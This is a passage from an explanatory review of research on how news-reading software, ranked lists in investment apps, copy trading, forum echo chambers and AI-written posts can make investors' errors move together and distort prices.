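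The effect was concentrated in press releases, which the newswire carries word for word, and was much weaker for articles by Dow Jones reporters, according to a summary of the study in CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*. In 2018 von Beschwitz and colleagues attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret, but in the 2020 journal version they emphasised that news analytics are particularly good at "seeing through" a company's positive spin. If the 2020 explanation is right, the scores reduce investor sentiment in these cases, because they stop traders from taking a company's optimism at face value.

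### Small, brief mistakes

The false alarms in the study come closest to amplified sentiment, because they made traders act on optimism or pessimism that the news did not justify. After April 2009, the price moved about 0.56 basis points further in the direction of the mistaken score within five seconds than it had for similar articles before, or 56 cents on $10,000 of shares. Prices began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of the move was gone after two minutes.

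The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on misses. Von Beschwitz and colleagues had no good comparison group from the same years, so they compared false alarms before and after the launch. Markets were becoming faster anyway, which alone would shift some of the price response into the first five seconds. The estimated reversal over the following two minutes, 0.66 basis points, was about the right size but not statistically significant. The average price path is better evidence of a real overreaction because prices turned back after 30 seconds, which a general speed-up would not cause.

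Three things kept the mistakes small. Anyone who read the NetSuite article could see that it hardly concerned NetSuite, and could sell to the programs that had just bought. The programs also had no reason to keep buying, unlike the indebted funds of August 2007, whose losses forced them to trade more. Finally, traders adjusted to the quality of the scores. In industries where RavenPack's scores had predicted prices better over the previous six months, the scores had a stronger effect on how the market responded to the next article.

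The errors were also largely unrelated from one company to the next. All the subscribers received the same wrong score for NetSuite, so their errors about that share were almost perfectly correlated. But an overly positive score for NetSuite doesn't help predict whether the next company's score will be too high or too low, and across hundreds of companies the errors roughly cancel. Keim told Knowledge at Wharton that this makes such distortions unlikely to cause flash crashes.

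The study covers only one provider, and von Beschwitz and colleagues expect the total effect of news-reading software to be much larger. Even if it were ten times the measured effect, a false alarm would move a price by about 0.06%, roughly half the average two-minute move after an important article.

### The hacked tweet of 23 April 2013

Most of these protections fail against a false headline about the whole country, because it affects every share in the same direction and careful reading does not reveal the mistake.

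At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and injuries to President Barack Obama. Users retweeted the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554 in two minutes, or 1%. The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters estimate quoted by KQED. Prices recovered about as quickly once the Associated Press and the White House denied the report.

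The speed of the fall led many people to blame algorithms, including those described in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015). But the timing suggests that people traded first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told *Fortune* that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Programs that trade on news usually respond within milliseconds, and most respond only to specific events such as the monthly jobs figures. Fifteen seconds is long enough for a person to read a tweet and place an order. Hunsader thought that programs that follow the market then joined the selling.

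It is also unclear how many programs could have read the tweet. One technology company had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009, but a provider of machine-readable news quoted in Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* left Twitter out of its service because tweets contained too much noise.

Hunsader also estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds, faster than in the 2010 Flash Crash. If he is right, programs may have deepened the fall by withdrawing from the market, whoever started it.

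### The false tariff pause of 7 April 2025

On the morning of 7 April 2025, US share prices were falling because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs. Someone misinterpreted a comment by Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, and an X account with about 700 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. PolitiFact found that Walter Bloomberg, an account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim two minutes later. The television channel CNBC then reported the claim on air, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC.

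The S&P 500 rose nearly 6% from its level just before a false headline about a Trump tariff pause, according to The Journal. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. The White House denied the report, and the gains disappeared. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reports a full swing of 8% in about 30 minutes.

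The spread of the headline resembles an information cascade. Reuters relied on CNBC, which had picked up the claim from social media, so reports that looked like separate confirmations all came from one misunderstanding. Seeing the claim in two or three places gave an investor no more evidence than seeing it once.

The evidence for blaming algorithms is again weak. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading, but gives no trading data. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered when they heard the rumour, so people were certainly reacting. But the rally had already begun when CNBC's presenters were trying to explain it, so some buyers, human or automated, had acted on social media posts or on the rising price.

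Prices and timing alone can't establish how much of a move came from people and how much from programs. Settling the question would take records that identify each account, like those the CFTC used to study the Flash Crash. Large moves can also happen without programs. A 90-day pause would have been very valuable to companies that depended on imports, so any investor who believed the headline had a good reason to buy.

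The 2013 fall was about 180 times as large as the average price distortion from a RavenPack false alarm, and the 2025 rise was about 1,000 times as large as that average. These comparisons exaggerate the danger of false headlines, because the two events are famous for having moved the market, while the RavenPack figure averages thousands of ordinary mistakes. But they do suggest that a mistake lasts longer when it is harder to check. A reader could check the NetSuite article in half a minute, whereas the false reports about the White House needed an official denial. Faster trading makes prices react sooner, but it doesn't speed up the denial.

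### Language models as sentiment readers

Adding up word values is a crude way to interpret news. "Company halves its losses" contains a bad word but reports good news, and a language model is much more likely to recognise this because it processes the whole sentence. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) reports one of the first tests of whether investors could profit from this ability, using models that are now several generations old.

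Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT to label headlines about US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They used headlines from October 2021 to December 2023 so that the model could not have learned the outcomes in training. Their simulated strategy bought shares with good headlines and shorted those with bad ones. For overnight news, it traded at the market open and closed its positions at the end of the day.

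With GPT-4, the strategy earned an average of 0.38% a day before trading costs, or more than 650% over the period. Costs of 0.1% for each purchase and later sale would have cut the total return to a little over 150%. About three-quarters of the daily return came from the shorted shares, and the predictions worked best for small companies. Small companies' shares are often expensive to borrow and hard to trade in volume, so a real fund would probably have earned much less.

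Older language models such as BERT and GPT-2 had little or no predictive power. Lopez-Lira and Tang took this as evidence that the profit came from understanding difficult text. GPT-4 also remained accurate on press releases, where simpler models struggled, which fits the 2020 finding about corporate spin.

These profits depended on investors underreacting to news. Suppose a headline justifies a 1% rise, but the price rises only 0.4% at first and takes two days to cover the rest. A fund that recognises the good news at once can buy and profit from the remaining 0.6%. Its orders push the price towards fundamental value, and the more funds do the same, the less profit remains. The predictions worked for two trading days and then stopped. If the model had only been detecting temporary sentiment, prices should have reversed afterwards.

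Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory implies that returns should shrink as more investors use language models. They tested this with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment by how much the return varies. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022 and 2.33 in 2023. They call this evidence suggestive, but the 6.54 covers only three months. ChatGPT became public at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so investors' use of them cannot explain most of the first drop. The second drop fits the theory better, but a single year's decline could also reflect chance or calmer markets. A convincing test would need data from later years and a measure of how many funds were trading on the same models.

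If returns did shrink because many funds adopted the same models, the funds' trades would have become more correlated while prices became more accurate, much as happened in the currency market. The risk is that the models share errors. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4 was too negative about share dealings by company executives and often too positive about convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares. Such errors don't cancel out across companies as RavenPack's did, because every company that issued convertible notes would tend to get too favourable a score. Newer models may have lost these biases, but funds that rely on the same model would still share whatever biases remain. Simulations of markets with many AI traders have begun to test what happens when all of them receive the same misinformation.

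## Ranked lists and copy trading in investment apps

Investment apps influence which shares people consider buying. Investors can choose from thousands of companies, but few look far beyond the ones that have already caught their attention. If an app shows the same 20 companies to millions of users, many of them may buy the same shares on the same day without communicating with each other.

### How a list can feed itself

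Suppose an app lists the 20 shares whose prices have moved most since the previous day's close. Good news lifts a small company's shares by 12%, which puts them in 15th place. Some users see them there and buy, and their orders raise the gain to 14%. The shares move up to ninth place, where more users see them and buy. The strength of this feedback loop, the g in the earlier arithmetic, depends on how many users buy what they see and on the size of the company.

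Two things slow the loop. The ranking starts afresh every day, so yesterday's rise doesn't keep a share on today's list. If the list also includes shares that have fallen, people who buy them push their prices back up, which moves them down the list. In that case the list may cause mispricing by delaying a justified fall rather than by exaggerating a rise.

### The most-bought shares on Robinhood

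Robinhood is a US brokerage that offered commission-free trading through a simple mobile app. Until August 2020 it published the number of users who held each stock, and a website called Robintrack collected the numbers about once an hour. At 3:46 p.m. on 3 August 2020, for example, 645,535 users held Apple. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied these counts from May 2018 onwards in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*. Because the counts measure people rather than money, a new holder who buys one share adds as much as one who buys a thousand, and an existing holder who buys more adds nothing.

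For each day, Barber and colleagues took the shares that at least 100 users already held and that had gained holders since the day before. They ranked these shares by percentage increase in holders and called the top 0.5% herding episodes. This produced 4,884 episodes, about nine a day, with a median increase in holders of 56%. "Herding" is a loose label, because the counts are evidence only of correlated buying.

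Robinhood users' buying was unusually concentrated. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for US individual investors in general. Those stocks then performed poorly, and the more sharply their number of holders had jumped, the worse they did.

| One-day rise in the number of holders | Episodes | Average return over the next 20 trading days, minus the market's |
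|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | Over 20,000 | −1.8% |
| Top 0.5% of risers each day (the main definition) | 4,884 | −4.7% |
| At least 50%, with 1,000 or more new holders | About 900 | −8.5% |
| At least 750% | 45 | −19.6% |

Under the main definition, three-quarters of the loss came in the first five days. The shares rose an average of 14% on the day of the episode, mostly by the time the market opened, so many users bought after most of the rise. The later fall reversed less than half of that rise. News and other buyers probably account for much of the part that lasted.

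Shares that have just jumped often fall back, so Barber and colleagues checked whether ordinary reversals could explain the losses. After they controlled for recent returns and the order imbalance of all individual investors, the five-day loss was still 2.6%, compared with 2.9% before. Losses also followed episodes that began with an overnight price fall, when an ordinary reversal would have raised the price.

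Company size mattered far more. Over five days, shares of companies worth less than $1 billion lost about 4% against the market, while those of larger companies had no measurable loss. This is consistent with the buying itself having pushed prices up, because the same number of small orders hardly moves the price of a company as large as Apple. Other traders could see Robinhood's public counts and bet against its users. Short selling in the affected shares jumped to many times its usual level, but it did not remove the overpricing on the day.

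Robinhood users as a group trailed the market by about 5.5% in the average episode, but their overall holdings did not do reliably worse than standard benchmarks. Most of their money was in shares other than the nine most popular that day.

### The app or its users?

Half of Robinhood's users had never invested before. Inexperienced investors tend to buy shares that catch their attention, so these users might have crowded into the same shares with any broker. Many Robinhood users also read Reddit's WallStreetBets, the forum later associated with the GameStop rally, which could have led them to the same companies even without a ranked list.

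Barber and colleagues used three Robinhood outages in 2020 to find out what its users were trading. During an outage, Robinhood's users could not trade but other brokers' customers could, so the drop in individual investors' share of all trades measures how much of that trading came from Robinhood. They compared this drop for stocks in general, for the 50 most popular on Robinhood, and for the 50 most likely to have a herding episode, judged by signs of attention such as extreme returns, unusual volume and Google searches.

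| Fall in individual investors' share of all trades | All shares | 50 most popular on Robinhood | 50 high-attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, nearly the whole day | 0.7 percentage points | 5.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 March, morning | 1.7 points | 6.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 18 June, around midday | 0.7 points | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |

During the outage on 2 March, individual investors' share of trading in high-attention stocks fell by more than a quarter from its usual level. The 18 June result for these stocks is much weaker and hardly differs from the figure for stocks in general. Unusually heavy trading probably did not cause the outages, since volume on 2 March ranked 12th among the 21 surrounding days and volume on 18 June was the lowest of its 21.

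An outage removes both the users and the app's display, so it cannot separate their effects. To separate them, Barber and colleagues studied the app's "Top Movers" list. Most financial websites list the day's biggest gainers and losers separately, and people search for gainers about twice as often. Robinhood put both on a single list of 20 shares, ranked by the size of the move in either direction. If the list influenced its users, they should have bought the losers about as eagerly as the gainers, and they did. Individual investors in general bought far fewer losers, with at least 130 fewer net purchases of a loser than of a gainer at the same rank.

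A second feature of the list helps rule out the possibility that Robinhood simply had more users who like to buy after a fall. The list left out companies worth less than $300 million, so Barber and colleagues compared big movers worth $300–350 million with similar movers worth $250–300 million. Nothing else important to investors should change at exactly $300 million. Companies just above the cutoff gained about 96 to 247 more Robinhood holders during the day than those just below it, depending on how the researchers adjusted for company size. When they repeated the test at $250 million, where the list had no cutoff, they found no jump.

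These two tests are good evidence that the display changed what people bought, but they are less informative about how much it mattered. Barber and colleagues had to reconstruct the lists from price moves, and the estimates at the cutoff vary a good deal with the method. Both tests also measure buying, not prices. The list cannot directly account for all the episodes either, because at least a quarter but somewhat under half of the companies in them were worth less than $300 million, too little to appear on it.

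When Barber and colleagues identified the same number of herding episodes among all US individual investors as on Robinhood, 73% involved the same shares on the same days. Robinhood's display probably strengthened a habit that other investors shared. In their draft, Barber and colleagues wrote that the app's features "can" be part of the explanation for attention-driven trading. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), Barber, Huang and colleagues wrote that they are.

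It is also unclear whether Robinhood's users made markets worse overall. Barber and colleagues cite Eaton, Green, Roseman and Wu, who found that volatility fell and trading became easier during the outages. They also cite Ozik, Sadka and Shen, who found that the growth of individual trading during the pandemic generally made trading cheaper.

### The front page of Chinese fund apps

A policy change in China made it possible to observe how ranked lists affect a market. Until 2012, investors there bought mutual funds from banks, brokers and fund companies, each with its own selection. Then the regulator allowed technology firms to sell funds, and apps such as Tiantian and Ant Financial's Alipay soon offered most of the funds in the country. By default, the apps usually ranked funds by their return over the past 12 months. A phone screen showed about 8 to 12 funds before the user had to scroll.

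Hong, Lu and Pan (2023), in *FinTech Platforms and Mutual Fund Distribution*, measured the net new money a fund receives each quarter as a share of its assets. Among equity funds, the top tenth by past return had average inflows of 3.03% a quarter in 2008–2012 and 20.84% in 2013–2017. In the United States, where no such change took place, the figure stayed at about 6%.

China's share market boomed and crashed in 2015, so comparing the two periods is not enough. Because funds joined the apps at different dates, Hong and colleagues could compare funds already on the apps with funds not yet on them in the same quarter. Joining raised the quarterly flow to a fund in the top tenth by about 14 percentage points, and the increase was similar in a sample that ended in 2014. The researchers also randomly shuffled which funds were on the apps and recalculated the estimate 1,000 times. The real estimate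 was larger than 94.9% of the shuffled ones for share funds and 99.8% for funds that mix shares and bonds. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the evidence is weaker for share funds.

The details suggest that the way the apps display funds drives the effect. For the three highest-ranked funds, the extra flow compared with funds ranked below 30th rose from 8% off the apps to 45% on them. For funds ranked 19th to 30th, it rose only from about 4% to 9%. The top-ten list based on 12 months of returns predicted the apps' effect on share-fund flows much better than lists based on 9 or 15 months, although the three periods overlap heavily and there is no good economic reason to prefer 12 months. Individual investors supplied most of the additional money. When a share fund in the top ten joined the apps, flows from individuals rose by 21 percentage points and flows from institutions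 by about 6.5.

Wenxi Jiang, who discussed an earlier draft at a conference, was not convinced that the apps had done anything new. In *Discussion of "FinTech Platforms and Mutual Fund Distribution"*, Jiang (2021) objects that the effect of the display cannot be told apart from salience, the pull of anything prominent, which researchers had already found in the *Wall Street Journal*'s fund rankings. Even if Jiang is right, the change in scale is important. A newspaper ranking reaches only its readers, who then have to go elsewhere to buy, whereas the apps combined the ranking with the purchase.

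The price of an ordinary mutual fund follows the value of its holdings, so buying the fund does not raise its price the way buying a share does. The buying pressure reaches the market when the manager invests the new money. If the manager buys more of the same shares, their prices may rise and improve the fund's ranking, which would complete the feedback loop. Hong and colleagues did not test this link, but they found that managers responded to the rankings. Funds near the top took on somewhat more risk, mostly by increasing their exposure to the overall market, which improves the odds of reaching the front page when the market is rising. The funds that reached the front page did not go on to outperform.

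### Copying other investors in the laboratory

Copy-trading platforms go further than ranked lists by also making the purchase for the user. The user picks another investor, known as a leader, and the platform repeats the leader's trades in the user's account in proportion to the user's budget. If 10,000 people copy one leader, their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1), so their average error is as large as the leader's.

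Copying is also concentrated among a few traders. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, collected data from four platforms and found that only about one in 80 ranked traders on eToro had any copiers. Across the four platforms, the top 5% of copied traders accounted for 61% to 93% of all copying relationships.

They then ran an experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student chose one of four assets, labelled A to D, and could sell at any point over 40 periods. All four started at a price of 100. A was safe, and risk increased from B to D. In each period D had a 4% chance of crashing permanently to 50, and otherwise it rose by 10% or fell by 3% with equal probability. A student who held D to the end therefore had an 80% chance of a crash. The average payoff from holding D to the end was about 118, compared with 122 for B and 126 for C, so only someone who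 enjoys risk should choose D. A separate test of the students' attitude to risk suggested that just 3 of the 176 did.

The students made the choice twice. Before the second round, one group saw a list of 80 earlier participants ranked by their first-round profit. Another group saw the same list with a button next to each person for copying that person's second-round result.

| Group | Students | Chose D in the second round |
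|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 80 | 32% |
| Saw the ranked list | 48 | 48% |
| Saw the ranked list and could copy | 48 | 65%, including those who copied someone who had chosen D |

Of the 17 students who copied someone in the group with the button, 12 copied the top earner and 15 copied a person who had chosen D. A ranking by profit favours risk-takers because the lucky holders of a risky asset rise to the top and the unlucky ones sink to the bottom, where fewer people look. In the whole group that could copy, 29% of the students never went past the first five names. Copying appealed most to the more cautious students, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

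The copiers earned good payoffs because the top earner happened to switch to the safer asset B in the second round. Apesteguia and colleagues attributed this to luck and judged the choices by the risk the students had meant to take. In the draft, they concluded that copy trading reduces welfare. The abstract of the 2020 journal version of *Copy Trading* keeps only the conclusion that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking.

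Prices in the experiment followed a random process that no purchase could affect, so the experiment is evidence about shared risk-taking, not mispricing. *Social trading, correlated retail investing and non-fundamental speculation* (Russ, 2025), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, uses a theoretical model to study how copying affects prices. In the model, copying makes small investors' trades more alike and increases their effect on prices, which gives professional investors an opportunity to profit from them. With a single trading date, copying makes it harder to trade without moving the price and leaves the accuracy of prices unchanged. With two dates, a modest amount of copying makes it easier to trade without moving the price and makes prices more accurate.

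### Copying in cryptocurrency markets

Cryptocurrency platforms also offer copy trading, and many record every trade publicly. Researchers can use these records to see why followers often do worse than the people they copy.

Suppose a coin costs $1.00, and each purchase of 1,000 coins raises the price by 10 cents while each sale of 1,000 lowers it by 10 cents. A leader buys 1,000 coins at an average of $1.05, which takes the price to $1.10. The followers' accounts then buy 1,000 coins between them at an average of $1.15, which takes it to $1.20. The leader then sells at an average of $1.15, and the followers sell next at an average of $1.05. The leader has made 10 cents a coin and the followers have lost the same amount, although nothing about the coin has changed. The trade also improves the leader's record, which attracts more followers.

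*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) covers meme coins, which people buy largely as jokes or fads, on a site where a formula raises the price with every purchase. Copiers, who buy after the traders they follow, are therefore automatically at a disadvantage, which the study calls the imitation penalty. The study tested several methods of choosing whom to copy. Under every method, the chosen traders made money on average and their copiers earned less. Copiers made an average profit under only one method, a system of several cooperating AI agents.

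The imitation penalty is less certain where other traders keep adding new offers to sell. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) reports a test in prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. Over ten days in October 2026, simulated copying made about 44 dollar-linked tokens, while copying with real money lost about 3. Most of this gap must have come from trades that appeared in only one version, because the 18 trades that closed in both had almost the same simulated and real losses, about 3.2 tokens. The sums are also too small to settle whether copying carries a penalty.

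Followers also take on the leader's risk of sudden, severe losses. In *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) tracked 10,395 accounts on the public leaderboard of Hyperliquid, an exchange where traders bet on price changes with borrowed money. Over 11 months, 2,621 accounts, about a quarter, blew up on days without a market-wide crash. Peng counted an account as blown up if it fell more than 70% from its peak, at least half of the fall came from trading losses, and it did not recover substantially within 30 days.

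Platforms often sell risk scores on the theory that a leader's behaviour deteriorates before the losses arrive. Of the blow-ups that Peng could examine, 69% came without a gradual warning such as rising leverage or missing safeguards, and only 9% showed a change in behaviour before the account had lost 10%. Peng, who works for an AI company, concludes that followers would do as well to watch the leader's balance and leave once it has fallen by a set amount. However, followers who set the same limit would all sell at once, which could set off a feedback loop. Peng chose accounts by size and had no data on their followers, so the study shows how often a leader could fail but not how much money followers would have lost.

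### From fixed rankings to learned recommendations

None of these lists requires machine learning. Robinhood ranked shares by the size of their price move, the Chinese apps ranked funds by past return, and the students saw a list in order of profit. A learned recommender instead uses records of what people have opened, bought and sold to predict what a particular user is likely to choose next, and ranks the options accordingly.

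The effect of position on the screen probably also applies to personalized lists, because it comes from people's limited attention and not from how an app calculates the order, but the effect of everyone seeing the same list may not. If an app shows all its users the same 20 shares, each share is on every list. If it gives each user 20 shares drawn evenly from 2,000, each share is on only 1% of the lists, and purchases spread out. Real recommenders fall somewhere in between, because they learn from what similar users did. If users tend to buy shares that have just jumped, a system that predicts purchases will learn to recommend those shares, recreating something like "Top Movers" without anyone having written that rule. Users' purchases would also become training data for later recommendations, creating a feedback loop that can operate even when prices do not move.

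Learned recommendations are also harder to study. Barber and colleagues could use a published cutoff at $300 million, and Hong and colleagues could rebuild the front page from past returns. A personalised list has no public formula, so a researcher would need the company's records or an experiment that randomly varies the recommendations. There is little sign so far that newer features have displaced simpler ones. Alipay later added "hot pick" funds, but its staff told Hong and colleagues that these attracted few investors compared with the performance ranking.

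The closest recent evidence on automated recommendations comes from pensions. In the experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), AI advised investors to choose either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, and the difference in their final choices was 36.8% as large as the difference between the two recommendations. The advice changed how investors spread their money, but had no detectable effect on how concentrated their portfolios were or how much return they could expect for the risk.

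A shared recommendation can skew investors' average judgment even if they follow it only partway. Suppose that a million investors each have an independent error of typical size 1, and that all of them move 37% of the way towards a single recommendation whose own error is also of size 1. Their independent errors nearly cancel out, but the shared error does not, so the average error is about 0.37 instead of almost zero. It would be smaller if the advice were tailored to each investor. Evidence from Chile suggests that such effects can influence market prices. Barber and colleagues cite a study by Da, Larrain, Sialm and Tessada, which found that an advisory firm's recommendations, made without AI, caused many pension savers to switch funds together and influenced market returns.

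In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to check whether their use of predictive data analytics and similar tools put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any such conflict, such as an app steering users towards frequent trading because the firm earned more from it. The proposal did not address correlated trading, so a list that did not favour the firm over its users could have sent them all to the same shares without breaching the rules. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others. It said in its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), that it did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

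## Echo chambers and AI-written posts on investor forums

Investors also narrow their own feeds by choosing whom to follow on forums and social networks. Those people's posts fill the feeds, which can turn into echo chambers. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, some users have also had language models write their posts, which makes persuasive text much easier to produce.

### Whom bulls and bears follow

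On the social network StockTwits, investors post short messages about particular shares and can tag them "bullish" if they expect the price to rise or "bearish" if they expect it to fall. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2021), in *Echo Chambers*, used these tags to study about 400,000 users and 33 million messages from January 2013 to June 2020. They also knew when each user chose to follow another, so they could see what the user had said about a share before choosing whose posts to receive.

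| In the 50 days after declaring a view on a share | Bulls | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Bullish accounts added, per declaration | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Bearish accounts added, per declaration | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Bullish share of the opinions in their feed | about 95% | about 65% |

Bulls were about five times as likely as bears to follow a bull. Over 50 days, a bull received 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. Bears still saw mostly bullish messages, because about 80% of all tagged messages on the network were bullish, so the echo chamber was much stronger for bulls.

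News about a company cannot explain the fivefold gap, because Cookson and colleagues also compared users who posted about the same share on the same day. After they allowed for each user's general habits, declaring a bullish view raised the chance of following more bulls than bears over the next few days by about 40%. The effect halved again when they compared the same user's views on the same share at different times. Part of the gap therefore comes from differences between people who tend to be bullish and people who tend to be bearish.

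The tendency to follow like-minded accounts was two to three times as strong among users who said they had just traded the share, so having money at stake did not remove it. It was only about 29% weaker among self-described professionals than among users who gave no experience level. It nearly doubled around earnings announcements, when both sides were about to receive the same facts. However, users were less likely to add like-minded accounts after the price had moved against them.

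### Worse predictions and heavier trading

The users' predictions were poor on average. Over the five trading days after a bullish message, shares returned about 1.9 percentage points less, relative to the market, than after a bearish one. The gap was 2.3 points when the user's feed had contained only one side of the argument for the previous 30 days, and about 1.4 points when it had been evenly split. Controlling for users' experience hardly changed the difference.

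StockTwits does not record trades, and Cookson and colleagues use later returns to judge the quality of the opinions, not to claim that echo chambers moved prices. But one would expect this pattern if bulls were posting about shares that optimism had already made too expensive. *The Social Signal*, a study of several investor platforms by Cookson, Lu and colleagues, found that optimism on social media predicted higher returns the next day. The StockTwits test skips that day and finds lower returns afterwards. Shared optimism may lift a price briefly before it falls back, but the two studies measured optimism differently, so their results cannot simply be combined.

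The link to trading volume is clearer. Suppose ten users follow Tesla, and the day's posts about it are two bullish and two bearish. If all ten users read all four posts, they have the same information. If five read only the bullish posts and five only the bearish ones, each group has fresh reasons to keep its view, and the groups are more likely to trade with each other. Cookson and colleagues found heavier trading on days when feeds were split like this. The increase was about as large as the one associated with more disagreement among the people posting. Split feeds also predicted continued disagreement over the next 50 days.

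Heavy trading of this kind differs from herding because when bulls buy from bears, their errors partly offset each other and the price need not move much. An echo chamber pushes a price away from value when one camp is larger or has more money than the other. On StockTwits, bullish messages outnumbered bearish ones by four to one, so the camps were probably unequal, but a few large short sellers can offset many small buyers.

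### What a ranking algorithm adds

StockTwits did not have a strong recommendation engine to suggest accounts or posts, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *The Financial Dangers Lurking in Echo Chambers*. Users built their feeds themselves. The study is therefore evidence that echo chambers form without an algorithm, but it cannot measure how much an algorithm would add.

An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted engagement could plausibly strengthen echo chambers a good deal. In the 50 days after declaring a view, bulls liked about 41 bullish posts and bears liked about three. An algorithm trained on those likes would put bullish posts at the top of a bull's feed. A chatbot that tends to confirm its user's view could have a similar effect without other people involved.

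Studies of social networks show that the order of posts in a feed affects how users engage with them. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people used a simulated Reddit feed in which researchers randomly varied the order of posts. Posts lower down received about 40% less engagement. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's real feed of popular posts, also found that a post's rank affected how much users engaged with it and in what way. However, engaging with a post is a much smaller step than buying a share, so ranking may not affect trading in the same way.

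The evidence on whether ranking changes opinions is mixed, and it concerns politics. According to Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X found that turning on the "For You" feed made their political opinions more conservative. The change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Earlier large experiments, including one with Meta, found that switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one did little to change attitudes.

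Both results could be right if an algorithm's effects continue after it is turned off. If a ranked feed leads someone to follow new accounts, that person keeps seeing their posts after the ranking stops. Similarly, on StockTwits, a burst of following like-minded accounts faded within about 30 days, but users' feeds remained different for at least 50. None of these experiments measured trading, so the size of any effect on investors is unknown.

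### GameStop, January 2021

Shares in GameStop, a struggling US chain of video-game shops, rose from under $20 at the start of January 2021 to a peak of $483 on 28 January. Users of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets had been urging one another to buy, partly to hurt the hedge funds that had shorted the shares.

They hoped for a short squeeze, a feedback loop like the one in August 2007 but with buying instead of selling. Short sellers who are losing money may have to buy the shares back, which raises the price and forces others to do the same. A gamma squeeze is a similar loop involving call options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Dealers who have sold call options often buy the shares as protection and have to buy more as the price rises.

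The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on the episode that October. The staff found that short sellers had bought back shares, which probably contributed to some of the price rises. But those purchases were a small part of all buying, as Fortune (2021) reported, and the price stayed high after their direct effects faded. The staff concluded that "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" that sustained the rise for weeks. They found no evidence of a gamma squeeze. According to Jim Hamilton Blog (2021), options trading favoured puts, which gain value when a price falls, and market makers were buying call options instead of selling them.

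Academics argued in *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the SEC needed more data to judge how far either kind of squeeze had driven the price. The SEC staff said they could not determine why people had bought. Some buyers may have believed in the company, some may have wanted to keep the squeeze going, and others may have bought because the price was rising.

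The evidence that recommendation algorithms mattered is indirect. De Giorgi, Hirt and Schüttler (2026), in *From Memes to Markets*, found that attention on WallStreetBets increased the number of Robinhood users who held a given stock, and that more attention had a larger effect. Their statistical method adjusts for many other influences but can miss unrecorded ones. Robinhood's public user counts ended in August 2020, so the data probably stop before the GameStop rally. The result also covers the forum as a whole, including posts that people sought out. Isolating the effect of Reddit's ranking would require its records of who saw which posts, or a change in the ranking during the rally. Without such evidence, a large forum of enthusiastic people is enough to explain the demand.

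### Detecting AI-written posts

Language models made it possible to ask whether the source of a post matters. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares posts about US companies from June 2022 to December 2024 on WallStreetBets and Seeking Alpha, a subscription website that publishes investment analysis.

| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
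| Checks before publication | More than 60 editors review every article | None |
| Reward for writing | Payment, partly based on views | Reputation points and recognition |
| Average length in the sample | 1,454 words | 114 words |
| Users | Average age 46, with about $1.5 million to invest | 72% under 29, in a 2020 survey |
| AI-written share | Peak of 13.7% in late 2023, then about 3% | Gradual rise to about 7% by the end of 2024 |

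The drop on Seeking Alpha followed a ban on AI-written articles at the end of November 2023.

Hirshleifer and colleagues identified AI writing with GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a text was written by a person, an AI or both. They counted the last two categories as AI use. They tested the program on 2,000 posts from before ChatGPT and 17,124 texts that three language models had written in the style of the two platforms, based on *Wall Street Journal* articles. GPTZero classified 98% correctly.

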